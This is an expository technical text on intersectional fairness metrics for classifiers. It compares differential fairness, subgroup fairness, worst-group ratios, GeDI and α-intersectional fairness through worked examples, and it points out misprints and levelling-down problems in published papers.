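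Under the FPR version, the threshold taken from the 80 per cent rule, ε ≤ 0.2231, allows the highest FPR to be at most 1.25 times the lowest, and only B of the five classifiers passes. Under the specificity version, the same threshold passes every classifier except E. It would even pass a classifier that flags 20 per cent of one group's honest members and nobody in another group.

Applying Foulds and colleagues' original definition to the actual negatives would mean computing ε for both labels and taking the larger value. The FPR version normally gives the larger value, because a flag is usually the rarer label for actual negatives. It is therefore closer to the original definition. The specificity version resembles the 80 per cent rule, which compares only the rates of the favourable outcome.

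### The objection to the FPR version

Maheshwari and colleagues explain in a footnote why they chose specificity. They write that Morina and colleagues overlooked that a higher FPR means worse performance, so harming all groups always improves the fairness score.

The objection holds when every group's FPR rises by the same number of points, but not for every increase. Adding ten points to each group's rate under classifier C moves the range from 4–18 per cent to 14–28 per cent. The FPR version falls from 1.504 to 0.693, although 1,000 more honest people are flagged, while the specificity version rises slightly, from 0.158 to 0.178. Doubling every group's rate under C, however, leaves the FPR version at 1.504, and raising only the worst group's rate makes it worse.

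Switching to specificity does not fix the problem, although the footnote suggests it does. Every group has a higher FPR under B than under A, yet the specificity version also scores B as fairer (0.050 for B against 0.140 for A). Any measure based only on the ratio between groups can reward levelling down, which is the paper's main objection to differential fairness and its reason for proposing a different measure.

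A stronger argument for using specificity comes from cases where some groups have no false positives. As in the original definition, ε is infinite if one group's rate is zero and another's is not, and zero is the best possible false-positive rate. If a classifier makes no false positives in three groups and flags 1 per cent of honest people in the fourth, ε is infinite under the FPR version but only 0.010 under the specificity version. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) hold in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a fairness measure should not encourage knowingly wrong predictions. The FPR version strongly encourages them here, because a developer could reduce ε from infinity to zero by flagging 1 per cent of honest people in the other three groups.

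Whether a higher FPR is worse for the people affected depends on what the positive label does. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn colleges about struggling students, treats "predicted successful" as the positive label. A false positive is then a struggling student whom the system predicts will succeed, so advisers may never notice that student. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the favourable outcome separately for each type of question. If the question is who stole some merchandise, for example, the favourable answer avoids the group the stereotype targets, but if the question is who is wealthy, the favourable answer picks that group.

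Swapping the labels can also turn one version into the other. If the benefits office calls "cleared" the positive label, the share of honest claimants that the classifier clears becomes the TPR, and Morina and colleagues' formula for TPR parity gives the specificity version. An auditor who reports ε therefore has to state which label counts as positive and which formula they used.

### A misprint in the specificity papers

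The source of the specificity version contains an error. In the experiments section, Maheshwari and colleagues give the performance measure for false positives as 1 − P(h(x) = 0 | y = 1), where h(x) is the classifier's label. P(h(x) = 0 | y = 1) is the false-negative rate, so the expression equals the true-positive rate, which the paper gives in its usual form one line earlier. The correct expression is 1 − P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0). *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) repeats the misprint.

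The error in the printed formula does not affect the published results. Both papers list the lowest and highest group FPR beside each value of differential fairness, so a reader can check the arithmetic. In the 2023 paper, an ordinary classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, has group FPRs between 0.08 and 0.36. Using specificity (1 − FPR) gives ln(0.92/0.64) = 0.36, which is the printed value, while using FPR would give ln(0.36/0.08) = 1.50. In the 2024 paper, the ordinary classifier on a dataset about patients' anxiety has group FPRs from 0.25 to 0.51, and ln(0.75/0.49) = 0.43 also matches the printed value. A programmer who implemented the formula as printed would measure TPR parity and get different numbers under the same name.

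### The Adult audit

Morina and colleagues tested their version on the Adult census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a standard model, gradient-boosted decision trees, and labelled people as high earners if the model's score reached 0.5. The groups combined gender, age (over 50 or not) and race. The training data cover about 32,000 people, more than 85 per cent of them white, so some groups were very small.

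Of all the measures calculated, FPR parity looked worst, with an ε of about 8.14, so one group's FPR was about 3,400 times another's. Since no FPR can exceed 100 per cent, the lowest group's FPR must have been below 0.03 per cent. It was probably much lower than that, because the classifier's overall FPR was 4.2 per cent.

A rate that low in a small group most likely means the classifier made no false positives there. In that case, the smoothing determined ε. Morina and colleagues added a pseudo-count of 0.01 to each tally to avoid dividing by zero, so a group with 400 negatives and no false positives would have an estimated FPR of 0.01/400.02, or 0.0025 per cent. With a pseudo-count of 0.1, the estimate would be ten times as high and ε would fall by about 2.3, even though the classifier had not changed.

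The specificity version would have given a much lower value for the same classifier. Morina and colleagues do not report the highest FPR in any group, but even if it had been 50 per cent, the specificity version would have been at most 0.69. It would have reached 8.14 only if the classifier had labelled nearly every low earner in some group a high earner.

The large value is harder to dismiss if a false positive is a benefit. Morina and colleagues suggest treating a prediction of high income as a decision to grant a loan, so a false positive is a low earner who gets a loan. A group with an FPR near zero almost never benefits from these mistakes, while other groups sometimes do. The objection about harming all groups then loses its force, because a higher FPR does not harm the applicants who get loans unless they cannot repay them.

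### Reducing the ratio after training

To reduce such gaps, Morina and colleagues proposed a post-processing method, which changes a finished classifier's outputs and leaves the model itself alone. It needs only the outputs and each person's protected attributes, and it combines two earlier ideas: random flipping of labels, from Hardt and colleagues, and separate thresholds for each group. Each group gets three numbers:

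1. a threshold, above which a score counts as positive;
2. the probability p₁ of keeping a positive label;
3. the probability p₀ of turning a negative label into a positive one.

If a group's FPR after thresholding is f, its new FPR is p₁ × f + p₀ × (1 − f). Classifier A flags 20 per cent of honest people in group 4 and 8 per cent in group 1. Setting p₁ to 0.5 for group 4 randomly drops half of its flags, which lowers its FPR to 10 per cent but also halves the share of real fraud caught there. Alternatively, setting p₀ to 0.13 for group 1 raises that group's FPR to 20 per cent, which closes the gap by flagging about 600 more honest people. The formula for ε does not distinguish between lowering one group's FPR and raising another's.

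The method chooses the combination with the lowest expected cost, where the user sets the cost of a false positive and of a false negative. Linear programming can find the best flipping probabilities because the cost and the constraints are linear in p₀ and p₁. The new error rates are linear, as the formula above shows for the FPR, and so is the total cost, which is a weighted sum of them. The fairness bound, which limits each group's FPR to at most e^ε times any other group's, is also linear because e^ε is constant once the user has picked ε.

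Thresholds are harder to optimize because the total loss jumps as a threshold passes each person's score. Gradient-based methods fail on such a function, so Morina and colleagues also used a gradient-free optimizer. When they combine thresholds with flipping, they can guarantee that a solution satisfies the fairness bound but not that it is the best one. Using thresholds alone avoids random decisions, which may be unacceptable in settings such as courts. But if the bound is too strict, the only thresholds that satisfy it may be those that give everyone the same label.

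They also prove when random flipping can make predictions more accurate. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, this happens only in a group where most of the positive predictions, or most of the negative ones, are wrong. They found one such group in the Adult data, a small and underrepresented one where the model was wrong more often than right.

For the Adult test, they aimed to shrink the largest ratio by a factor of 400, which meant lowering ε from 8.14 to 8.14 − ln 400 = 2.15. They applied this limit to equalized odds, so it covered the TPRs as well. Under this limit, one group's FPR could still be 8.6 times another's. The results on the training data follow, with both kinds of error weighted equally, so the expected cost equals the share of people misclassified.

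| Model | TPR | FPR | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 54.50% | 4.22% | 14.16% |
| Best thresholds, no fairness limit | 54.81% | 4.27% | 14.12% |
| Flipping only | 54.34% | 4.26% | 14.23% |
| Group thresholds only | 59.95% | 7.59% | 15.40% |
| Best thresholds, then flipping | 54.65% | 4.25% | 14.15% |
| Thresholds and flipping together | 53.76% | 4.00% | 14.17% |

All four fairness-constrained models reached the target on the training data, according to the smoothed estimate. Flipping barely reduced accuracy. Group thresholds alone raised the misclassification rate by more than a percentage point and nearly doubled the overall FPR.

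The pattern was similar on the separate test data, where flipping alone misclassified 14.70 per cent and group thresholds misclassified 15.78 per cent. The test data table gives 14.16 per cent for the original labels, the same figure as for the training data, but the TPR and FPR beside it imply about 14.6 per cent. Flipping therefore raised the error rate on new data by about a tenth of a percentage point, not the half point calculated from the printed figure.

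The 400-fold reduction was possible with so little loss of accuracy because the lowest FPR was so small. According to the published flipping probabilities, the method turns 1 per cent of low-income predictions into high-income ones for Black women aged 50 or under, and 7 per cent for women over 50 in the "Other" race category. (The list gives two different values for Asian-Pacific Islander women over 50.) Turning 1 per cent of negative labels positive at random raises a group's FPR from zero to 1 per cent, which is enough to bring a ratio in the thousands down to single digits if no other group's FPR exceeds 9 per cent. Because the affected groups are small, the extra errors hardly change the overall figures. In the loan example, the flips give loans to a few women whom the model would have refused. If the positive label were a fraud flag, the same flips would cause randomly chosen honest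 women to be investigated, and ε would improve by just as much.

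## Size-weighted and worst-case alternatives

Differential fairness gives a group of 50 people the same weight as a group of 5,000, which is why a few random flips in tiny groups could cut ε so sharply on the Adult data. Subgroup fairness instead multiplies each group's deviation by the group's size. Simpler measures leave out size and use only the worst-off group's result, or the gap between the worst-off and best-off groups.

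### False-positive subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues define subgroup fairness separately for positive labels and for false positives. The false-positive definition requires, for every group g in a family that the auditor fixes in advance,

P(g, Y = 0) × |FPR − FPR(g)| ≤ γ

Here P(g, Y = 0) is the probability that a random person belongs to g and is truly negative. FPR is the false positive rate among all negatives, and FPR(g) is the rate among the negatives in g. A classifier's score is the smallest γ that satisfies the bound.

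The product measures how far the number of flags in a group is from what the average rate would give, as a share of all honest claimants. Classifier A flags 10.1 per cent of the 10,000 honest claimants. At that rate it would flag 505 of the 5,000 in group 1, but it flags only 400. The shortfall of 105, divided by 10,000, is 0.0105. In group 4 the average rate would give 50.5 flags and A makes 100, an excess of 49.5, or about 0.0050. A's γ is therefore 0.0105, which comes from the large group that A flags least often. C's γ of 0.0080 also comes from group 1, while B's γ of 0.0018 comes from group 4.

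These figures use each group's share of the negatives, whereas the definition uses its share of everyone. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* converts them to the definition's values by multiplying by the proportion of people who are truly negative. If 90 per cent of claimants are honest, A's γ becomes 0.0095. The conversion does not change the ranking of classifiers on one dataset, but values from datasets with different proportions of negatives are not comparable.

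Because larger groups carry more weight, γ also depends on which groups the family includes. If groups 3 and 4 are women, A flags 310 honest women, 108 more than it would at the average rate. This makes γ 0.0108, more than any of the four groups produces alone. Foulds and colleagues found the same effect in the COMPAS data, where γ was 0.0656 for gender but 0.0604 for race and gender together. An auditor who lists only the finest groups can therefore get a lower γ by adding an attribute.

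### Worst group, gap and ratio

The worst-group FPR is the highest false-positive rate of any group, and the largest gap is that rate minus the lowest rate. The table lists both alongside γ and the FPR version of ε.

| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, FPR version | 0.916 | 0.201 | 1.504 | B, A, C |
| γ, shares of negatives | 0.0105 | 0.0018 | 0.0080 | B, C, A |
| Worst-group FPR | 20% | 22% | 18% | C, A, B |
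| Largest gap | 12 points | 4 points | 14 points | B, A, C |
| Lowest FPR ÷ highest | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.22 | B, A, C |

B ranks first on every measure of difference, although every group has its highest rate under B. C ranks first only on worst-group FPR, which is also the only one of the five measures that an honest member of group 4 could use to choose the classifier least likely to flag them. γ ranks A and C differently from the other measures of difference because the large groups' rates are closer to the overall rate under C than under A.

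Researchers still use unweighted gaps widely. *APFEx* (2025), a method for training fairer models, reports the largest gap in true-positive rates between intersectional groups. *FairReL* (2026), a detector of faked face images, mainly measures fairness by summing six gender–race groups' deviations from the overall FPR. Its stated reason for using FPR is that real faces vastly outnumber fakes and the harm lies in flagging a real one. The sum of deviations is 16 points for A, 5 for B and 17 for C.

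The ratio in the last row comes from *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021). Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan calculate any chosen performance measure for every intersectional group and divide the smallest value by the largest, so 1 means equality. For a single rate, the ratio is e^(−ε), so it ranks classifiers exactly as differential fairness does. For several output classes, they take the worst ratio over all classes. They call this an equalized odds ratio, but the formula does not condition on the true label, so it equals e^(−ε) under the original definition of differential fairness. For the imaginary University X, it would be 0.22.

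Their case study is a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Its false-negative rate is the share of students who passed but whom the model expected to fail. That rate was 2.6 per cent for non-white students and 1.0 per cent for white students, a ratio of 0.40. For men and women it was 1.7 and 0.6 per cent, a ratio of 0.36. Combining the attributes gives these rates:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
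|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.24% | 3.87% | 0.72% | 0.38% |
| Men | 1.95% | 6.53% | 2.68% | 1.49% |

Asian women had the lowest rate and Black men the highest. The ratio of the lowest to the highest is 0.0367, which the paper reports as 0.036. Women had a lower rate than men overall, but Black women had a higher rate than white or Asian men.

Part of the fall from about 0.4 to 0.04 comes from separating Asian, Black and Hispanic students, whom the race-only comparison had merged, rather than from crossing race with gender. The rate for all Black students must lie between 3.87 and 6.53 per cent, so an audit by race alone with four categories would have given a ratio of at most 0.26.

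The lowest rate may also rest on a single error. One error among 417 students would give 0.2398 per cent, the unrounded rate for Asian women. If so, a second error would have left white women with the lowest rate and raised the ratio to 0.058. Using true-positive rates instead, as the paper's equal opportunity ratio does, changes the ratio more. Those rates range from 93.5 to 99.8 per cent, a ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the 80 per cent rule.

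### Why weight by size?

Kearns and colleagues weight by group size because auditors see only a sample and need the violations in it to match those in the population, for every group at once. The sampling error of a rate calculated from *n* people is proportional to 1/√*n*, so it can be very large in a small group. Multiplying by the group's share, *n*/*N*, makes the error proportional to √*n*/*N*, which never exceeds 1/√*N*. Under classifier A, the standard error of the FPR is 1.8 percentage points in group 4 and 0.4 in group 1. After weighting, it is 0.09 points in group 4 and 0.19 in group 1.

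Their theorem bounds the difference between the weighted violation in the sample and the true one, for every classifier in a class and every group in the family. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*, where *m* is the total sample size, and loosens as the classes of classifiers and groups grow richer. It requires no minimum number of people per group.

Foulds and colleagues object that the weight discounts the minorities a fairness measure should protect. In their toy example, a majority gets the positive label with probability 0.8 and a minority with probability 0.1, while the minority's share of the population, *p*, varies. Both groups then have the same weighted deviation, 0.7 × *p* × (1 − *p*):

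| Minority's share | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |

From one row to the next, γ falls by a factor of 25, although nothing changes for a member of the minority. This fall is correct if γ is meant to reflect how many people the disparity affects. Foulds and colleagues compare that view to total utilitarianism, in which large benefits to many people can outweigh harm to a few. They do not reject subgroup fairness altogether, but they argue that it does not capture intersectional principles.

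Because they drop the weight, their theorem needs a reasonable amount of data from every group, which they consider feasible for two or three attributes, or about 4 to 32 groups. The theorem bounds the error in each group's rate but not the error in ε, which depends on the logarithms of the rates and so changes quickly when a rate is near zero. If an auditor knows a rate of 2 per cent only to within one percentage point, its logarithm can be off by as much as 0.69.

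Gohar and Cheng report Youjin Kong's sharper objection that a measure that leaves out groups because they are hard to estimate contributes to the gerrymandering it was supposed to prevent. Kearns and colleagues could answer that nobody can certify a group's rate from a few cases, whether or not the measure weights groups by size.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) separates the size of a group from the strength of the evidence. It compares each group with everyone else, computes a confidence interval for the difference, and counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. It calls this distance the significant excess and averages it over all groups. Under classifier B, group 4's FPR is 3.8 points above everyone else's, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.1 to 7.6, so the excess is 0.1 points. Under C, the difference is 13.1 points and the excess is 9.7. If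 group 4 had half as many negatives, its interval under B would include zero and its excess would be zero.

This discount disappears as an auditor collects more data, but the weight in γ remains. The discount still favours the classifier when data are scarce, and the paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go uncertified.

The paper also shows that ignoring this uncertainty during training can make predictions worse. In the training sample from German Credit, a loan dataset, groups had about 11 creditworthy people on average, and hardly any gap in true-positive rates was statistically significant. A penalty that counted only significant gaps kept the log loss, a measure of prediction error, at about 0.53. Without the significance threshold, the loss rose to about 0.69, the same as for a model that gives everyone a probability of one half.

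### Training a classifier against each measure

Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks to reduce ε directly. They add a penalty to the usual prediction loss, so that training minimizes

prediction loss + λ × max(0, ε − ε₁)

where ε₁ is the target and λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. If ε is below the target, the penalty is zero. ε has to respond smoothly to the network's parameters, and a count of yes/no decisions does not. They therefore use soft counts, which add up the predicted probabilities in each group, for training and report hard counts of the actual decisions as well. The first 50 of 500 training steps ignore fairness, which helps the network settle.

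Because ε depends only on the highest and lowest group rates for one outcome, each training step acts directly on only two groups. The slope of ln *p* is 1/*p*, so the penalty pushes harder on the lower rate. With rates of 4 and 18 per cent, the upward push on the lower rate is 4.5 times as strong as the downward push on the higher one. For a harmful label such as a fraud flag, the penalty would therefore favour flagging more people in the best-treated group.

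For comparison, they trained a second kind of network with γ in place of ε. In the hard-count COMPAS results below, both measures concern parity of outcomes, not false positives.

| Training target | Accuracy | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70.0% | 0.897 | 0.062 |
| ε = 0.2231 | 68.4% | 0.671 | 0.045 |
| γ = 0 | 69.0% | 0.825 | 0.017 |
| ε = 0 | 68.6% | 0.207 | 0.015 |

The network trained for ε = 0.2231, the 80 per cent rule, and the one trained for γ = 0 each do better on their own measure, but the two targets are not equally strict. When both targets are zero, the ε-trained network has the lower ε and the lower γ, and its accuracy is 0.4 points lower. On the Adult data it also does better on both measures, but its accuracy is 81.1 per cent, against 83.5 per cent for the γ-trained network. On COMPAS, the network trained for the 80 per cent rule missed its target by a wide margin.

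Foulds and colleagues conclude that training on ε often improves γ greatly, while training on γ improves ε only modestly. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) did not find that pattern in a later experiment, reported in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*. They set each training penalty to reduce its own measure to 20 per cent of its value in the original data. The table gives their COMPAS results on held-out data as percentages of the original values, with the prediction loss in the last column.

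| Measure constrained | ε | γ | GeDI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 100 | 100 | 0.611 |
| ε | 50 | 82 | 79 | 0.609 |
| γ | 70 | 22 | 37 | 0.619 |
| GeDI | 34 | 20 | 23 | 0.620 |

Here, constraining ε left γ at 82 per cent. One likely reason is that ε was calculated for the positive label only, which is a weaker requirement than the original definition. The constraint on ε also generalized worst to new data, where the figure rose to 50 per cent from 20 per cent in training.

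### Measures that do not list the groups

GeDI, short for Generalized Disparate Impact, is Giuliani and Lombardi's own measure. It replaces the list of groups with a small neural network, f, that turns a person's protected attributes into one number. Training adjusts f until that number is as closely tied to the outcome y as possible:

GeDI = the largest value, over f, of cov(f, y) / σ(f)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The network can take age or income as a continuous number, and it can draw on similar groups to estimate a rate for a small one.

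When all the attributes are categorical, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the maximizing f assigns each person their group's outcome rate, so GeDI equals the standard deviation of the group rates, weighted by group size. In Foulds and colleagues' toy example it is 0.7 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the minority's share of the population. This gives 0.35 when the minority is half the population and 0.07 when it is 1 per cent. GeDI therefore also discounts small groups, but less steeply than γ, although its designers criticize subgroup fairness for overlooking them. They also state that for a two-valued attribute GeDI equals the difference between the two groups' rates, but that is true of their earlier version, which divides by the variance, and not of this one.

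Giuliani and Lombardi restrict GeDI to parity of outcomes because they think error-rate measures accept existing inequality as merit. An auditor could still apply the formula to the true negatives alone. With a fully flexible f, GeDI would then be 0.031 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.032 for C. *MIFair* (2026) is similar but uses mutual information, which measures how much a person's protected attributes reveal about the benefit they receive. Like GeDI, it averages over the population, so small groups count for less.

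Other researchers keep the groups but use optimization to search them. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) compares two sets of people, such as those a classifier flags and those it clears, and finds the group whose share differs most between them. Under A, group 1 makes up 39.6 per cent of the honest people flagged and 51.2 per cent of those cleared, a discrepancy of 0.116. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this discrepancy equals the subgroup-fairness violation divided by the product of the overall flagged and cleared rates. For any one classifier, this divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is worst on both measures.

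The discrepancy and γ can still rank classifiers differently, because the divisor changes with the overall rate. C's discrepancy of 0.151 is worse than A's, but its γ is better.

The search for the worst group matters when there are many attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case and used a fast heuristic instead. The mixed-integer study compared that heuristic with an exact solver on census data, where twelve attributes produced 56 million groups. The solver consistently found groups with notably larger violations, so a classifier that passes the heuristic audit may still break the limit. Training classifiers with the solver never required constraints on more than 47 groups, because few came close to the limit. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies in every group of a large family, which poses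 a similar search problem.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

All these measures assume that the records show the outcome the classifier was trying to predict, which is often untrue in medicine. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment, a model flags 80 of them, and treatment keeps 40 of those 80 well. In the records, those 40 look like false positives, although the model flagged them correctly. If doctors treat one group more often than another, or the treatment works better in one group, this error distorts the comparison between groups.

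Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, define error rates by the outcome a patient would have had without treatment, Y⁰. A group's counterfactual false positive rate is P(flagged | Y⁰ = 0, group). To estimate it, they use only untreated patients and give more weight to those whose characteristics usually lead to treatment. If doctors treat three out of four patients of a certain kind, each untreated patient of that kind counts as four. The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated.

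They summarize the group rates by the average, maximum and variance of the gaps between all pairs of groups. The average weights every group equally, but a single outlier barely affects it when there are many groups. If 59 of 60 groups share the same rate and one is 30 points higher, the average gap is only one point, so they also report the maximum. For the ordinary FPRs of the example classifiers, the average gap is 6.7 points for A, 2.2 for B and 7.5 for C.

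*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) estimated counterfactual error rates by race and gender for clinical models built on American health records, in a scenario that randomizes group membership. False-positive rates were low in every group, and false-negative rates varied more. The confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and no group had consistently higher rates across the patient sets. Intervals that wide are compatible with equal treatment, but a moderate disparity in a small group would also go undetected.

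## Levelling down and α-intersectional fairness

A developer can lower ε, the value of differential fairness, by flagging more honest people in the best-treated group. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In *Palmer v Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let stand a decision by the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close all its public swimming pools after it was ordered to desegregate them, which left Black and white residents equally without public pools. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers of fair classifiers often do something similar without noticing.

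### The objection in steps

Their argument comes down to five claims:

1. A measure of difference depends only on how the groups' rates compare, and carries no information about how good or bad those rates are.
2. A developer can therefore improve it either by helping the worst-off group or by harming better-off groups.
3. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that is equal enough, and harming better-off groups is often part of the cheapest way to get there.
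4. Where the rate matters to people, this harm is real, and helping the worst-off group does not require it.
5. A change that harms some people and benefits nobody does not make a system fairer.

If all five claims hold, a fall in ε or in the largest gap does not show that a classifier has become fairer. Claims 1 and 2 are arithmetic, and claims 3 and 4 depend on how training works. Claim 5 is a moral premise that a strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, would reject.

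Claim 3 follows from how classifiers assign labels. Most give each person a score, and they are least reliable for people whose scores lie near the threshold. Changing the labels of these borderline people shifts a group's true-positive rate (TPR) substantially with little loss of accuracy. A developer who wants equal TPRs with the least loss of accuracy will therefore turn borderline negatives into positives in the group with the lower TPR and borderline positives into negatives in the other. Raising the lower TPR all the way to the higher one would mean relabelling people about whom the classifier is more confident, which causes more errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others that the two-sided strategy is optimal when the scores are well calibrated.

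Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower TPR for Black patients than for white patients. The developer first lowers the risk threshold for Black patients, accepting more false alarms, until any further change would reduce accuracy too much. This narrows the gap, and the developer can close the rest by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. Doctors will then miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

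To see whether real tools behave this way, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult income data. They let its decision trees grow deeper than the default so that the models could treat the groups differently. They then equalized the positive prediction rate, TPR and true-negative rate in turn. Each time, the toolkit raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. Women started with the higher true-negative rate, so equalizing it increased false positives among women. A code sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360 produced the same pattern on the German Credit data.

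These runs support claim 3 but not claim 4, since the better-off group's loss might have been necessary. In a further comparison on the Adult data, enforcing ordinary parity of outcomes raised the rate of positive predictions for women and lowered it for men. Mittelstadt and colleagues then built a classifier that gave women the same higher rate and left men's rate and accuracy unchanged, so the men's loss was not necessary for the women's gain. The comparison uses only one dataset, and they drew their trade-off curves from training data because results on new data were noisier.

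The comparison also assumes that positive predictions are not scarce. If a bank has a fixed number of loans, it can lend to more women only by lending to fewer men. The men's loss makes the women's gain possible, so it is not levelling down. Correct clearances in a fraud check are not scarce in this way, unless the office must fill a quota of investigations.

Some methods do worse than claim 3 predicts. Mittelstadt and colleagues report a 2022 computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods made TPRs more equal by lowering the average TPR of every group. None of the methods examined used held-out data to determine error rates. Large image models make almost no errors on their training images, so training error is a poor guide to how groups will fare on new images. Mittelstadt and colleagues think these methods probably made the models worse, which shrank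 the gaps as a side effect.

They consider measured differences a useful warning but object to choosing a model by them. They also allow that levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the law. It meant this as a temporary step towards extending marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Developers who level down by default have no such purpose.

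### The case against differential fairness

Maheshwari and colleagues applied the objection to differential fairness using an example with two models, F and G. The table gives the TPRs of each model's worst-off and best-off groups.

| | Worst-off group | Best-off group | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 60% | ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 |
| G | 65% | 95% | ln(0.95/0.65) = 0.38 |

G has a higher TPR than F for both groups, yet F's ε is less than half of G's. An auditor who relied on ε would recommend replacing G with F, which would lower the worst-off group's TPR by 15 percentage points and the best-off group's by 35.

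They add that levelling down is harder to spot when there are many groups, because the worst-off and best-off groups each contain few people. Suppose 10,000 negatives are spread evenly over 60 groups, about 167 in each. Raising the best-treated group's false-positive rate (FPR) from 8 to 14 per cent adds about ten false flags, which raises the overall FPR by only 0.1 percentage points. To a developer who watches only ε and overall accuracy, the classifier will look fairer, with almost no loss of accuracy.

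In their experiments, Maheshwari and colleagues use a broad test for levelling down. A method fails if either its best-off or its worst-off group does worse than under a model trained without a fairness constraint. A method therefore fails if it raises the best-off group's FPR from 8 to 9 per cent, even if it cuts the worst-off group's from 36 to 34 per cent. Mittelstadt and colleagues would count this as levelling down only if the worst-off group's gain did not depend on the best-off group's loss.

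### The definition of α-intersectional fairness

To take account of how well groups do as well as how far apart they are, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed α-intersectional fairness, or IF. It uses any performance rate m for which higher is better, such as the TPR or specificity. A group's error is 1 − m, so for specificity the error is simply the FPR. For a pair of groups, they define

I = α × Δabs + (1 − α) × Δrel

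Δabs = the higher of the two groups' errors

Δrel = the lower of the two errors ÷ the higher

The classifier's IF is the largest I over all pairs of groups, and a lower IF counts as fairer. The weight α runs from 0, where only the relative part remains, to 1, where only the absolute part remains and IF equals the worst group's error.

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend three settings:

- α = 0.75 if misclassification costs some groups more than others, or if the data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable because of historical under-representation. Their example of unequal costs is student financial aid, where a refusal has a greater effect on minority students.
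- α = 0.25 if no group is significantly worse off and errors cost about the same for everyone, or if the law requires similar outcomes, as the 80 per cent rule does.
- α = 0.50 if nothing is known about the setting. They used this value in their experiments.

They also suggest plotting IF for every α, and they acknowledge that leaving the choice to practitioners invites abuse.

### The relative part runs the wrong way

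The relative part, as printed, equals 1 when two groups have the same error and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Since lower values count as fairer, a wider gap improves the score. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest people in each of two groups, and another flags 20 per cent in one group and nobody in the other. At α = 0.5, the equal classifier scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60. The unequal one scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, a sixth of the equal classifier's score, so it counts as fairer.

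Replacing the ratio with 1 minus the ratio corrects the direction of the relative part. The corrected part equals the gap between the two errors divided by the worse error, so it ranges from 0, when the groups are equal, to 1. The table compares each example classifier's best and worst groups under both forms at α = 0.5.

| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest FPR | 8%, 20% | 18%, 22% | 4%, 18% | |
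| IF as printed | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.20 | C, A, B |
| IF corrected | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | B, A, C |

For C, the printed form gives 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × (0.04/0.18) = 0.20, and the corrected form gives 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.04/0.18) = 0.48. The correction completely reverses the order.

Several of Maheshwari and colleagues' own statements hold only if they meant 1 minus the ratio. The clearest concerns F and G. They state that the two models swap places at α = 0.81, with G less fair below that value and F less fair above it. Under the printed form the models never swap, because F has both the higher worst-group error (0.50 against 0.35) and the higher ratio (0.80 against 0.14). Under the corrected form the two values are

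F: 0.50α + 0.20(1 − α)

G: 0.35α + 0.86(1 − α)

which are equal at α = 0.81. Other plausible relative parts give different crossovers:

| Relative part | F | G | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower error ÷ higher error (as printed) | 0.80 | 0.14 | none |
| 1 − lower error ÷ higher error | 0.20 | 0.86 | α = 0.81 |
| Higher error ÷ lower error | 1.25 | 7.00 | α = 0.97 |
| Difference between the errors | 0.10 | 0.30 | α = 0.57 |
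| 1 − lower performance ÷ higher performance | 0.17 | 0.32 | α = 0.50 |

Their Proposition 1 states that pairing the best and worst groups always gives the largest I, so an auditor can ignore the other pairs. This is true of the corrected form, since the extreme pair has both the highest error and the widest gap, but false of the printed form. Under classifier A, the extreme pair gives 0.30, but groups 3 and 4, with FPRs of 14 and 20 per cent, give 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45. If a group may also be paired with itself, as the formula allows, the ratio is 1 and the maximum is always α times the worst group's error plus the constant 1 − α, so the relative part has no effect on the ranking.

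The printed form also conflicts with their statement that α = 0 recovers the ordering of differential fairness. At α = 0 it gives A, B and C values of 0.40, 0.82 and 0.22, so C is fairest and B least fair. Under differential fairness, B is fairest and C least fair, whether calculated from FPRs or specificities.

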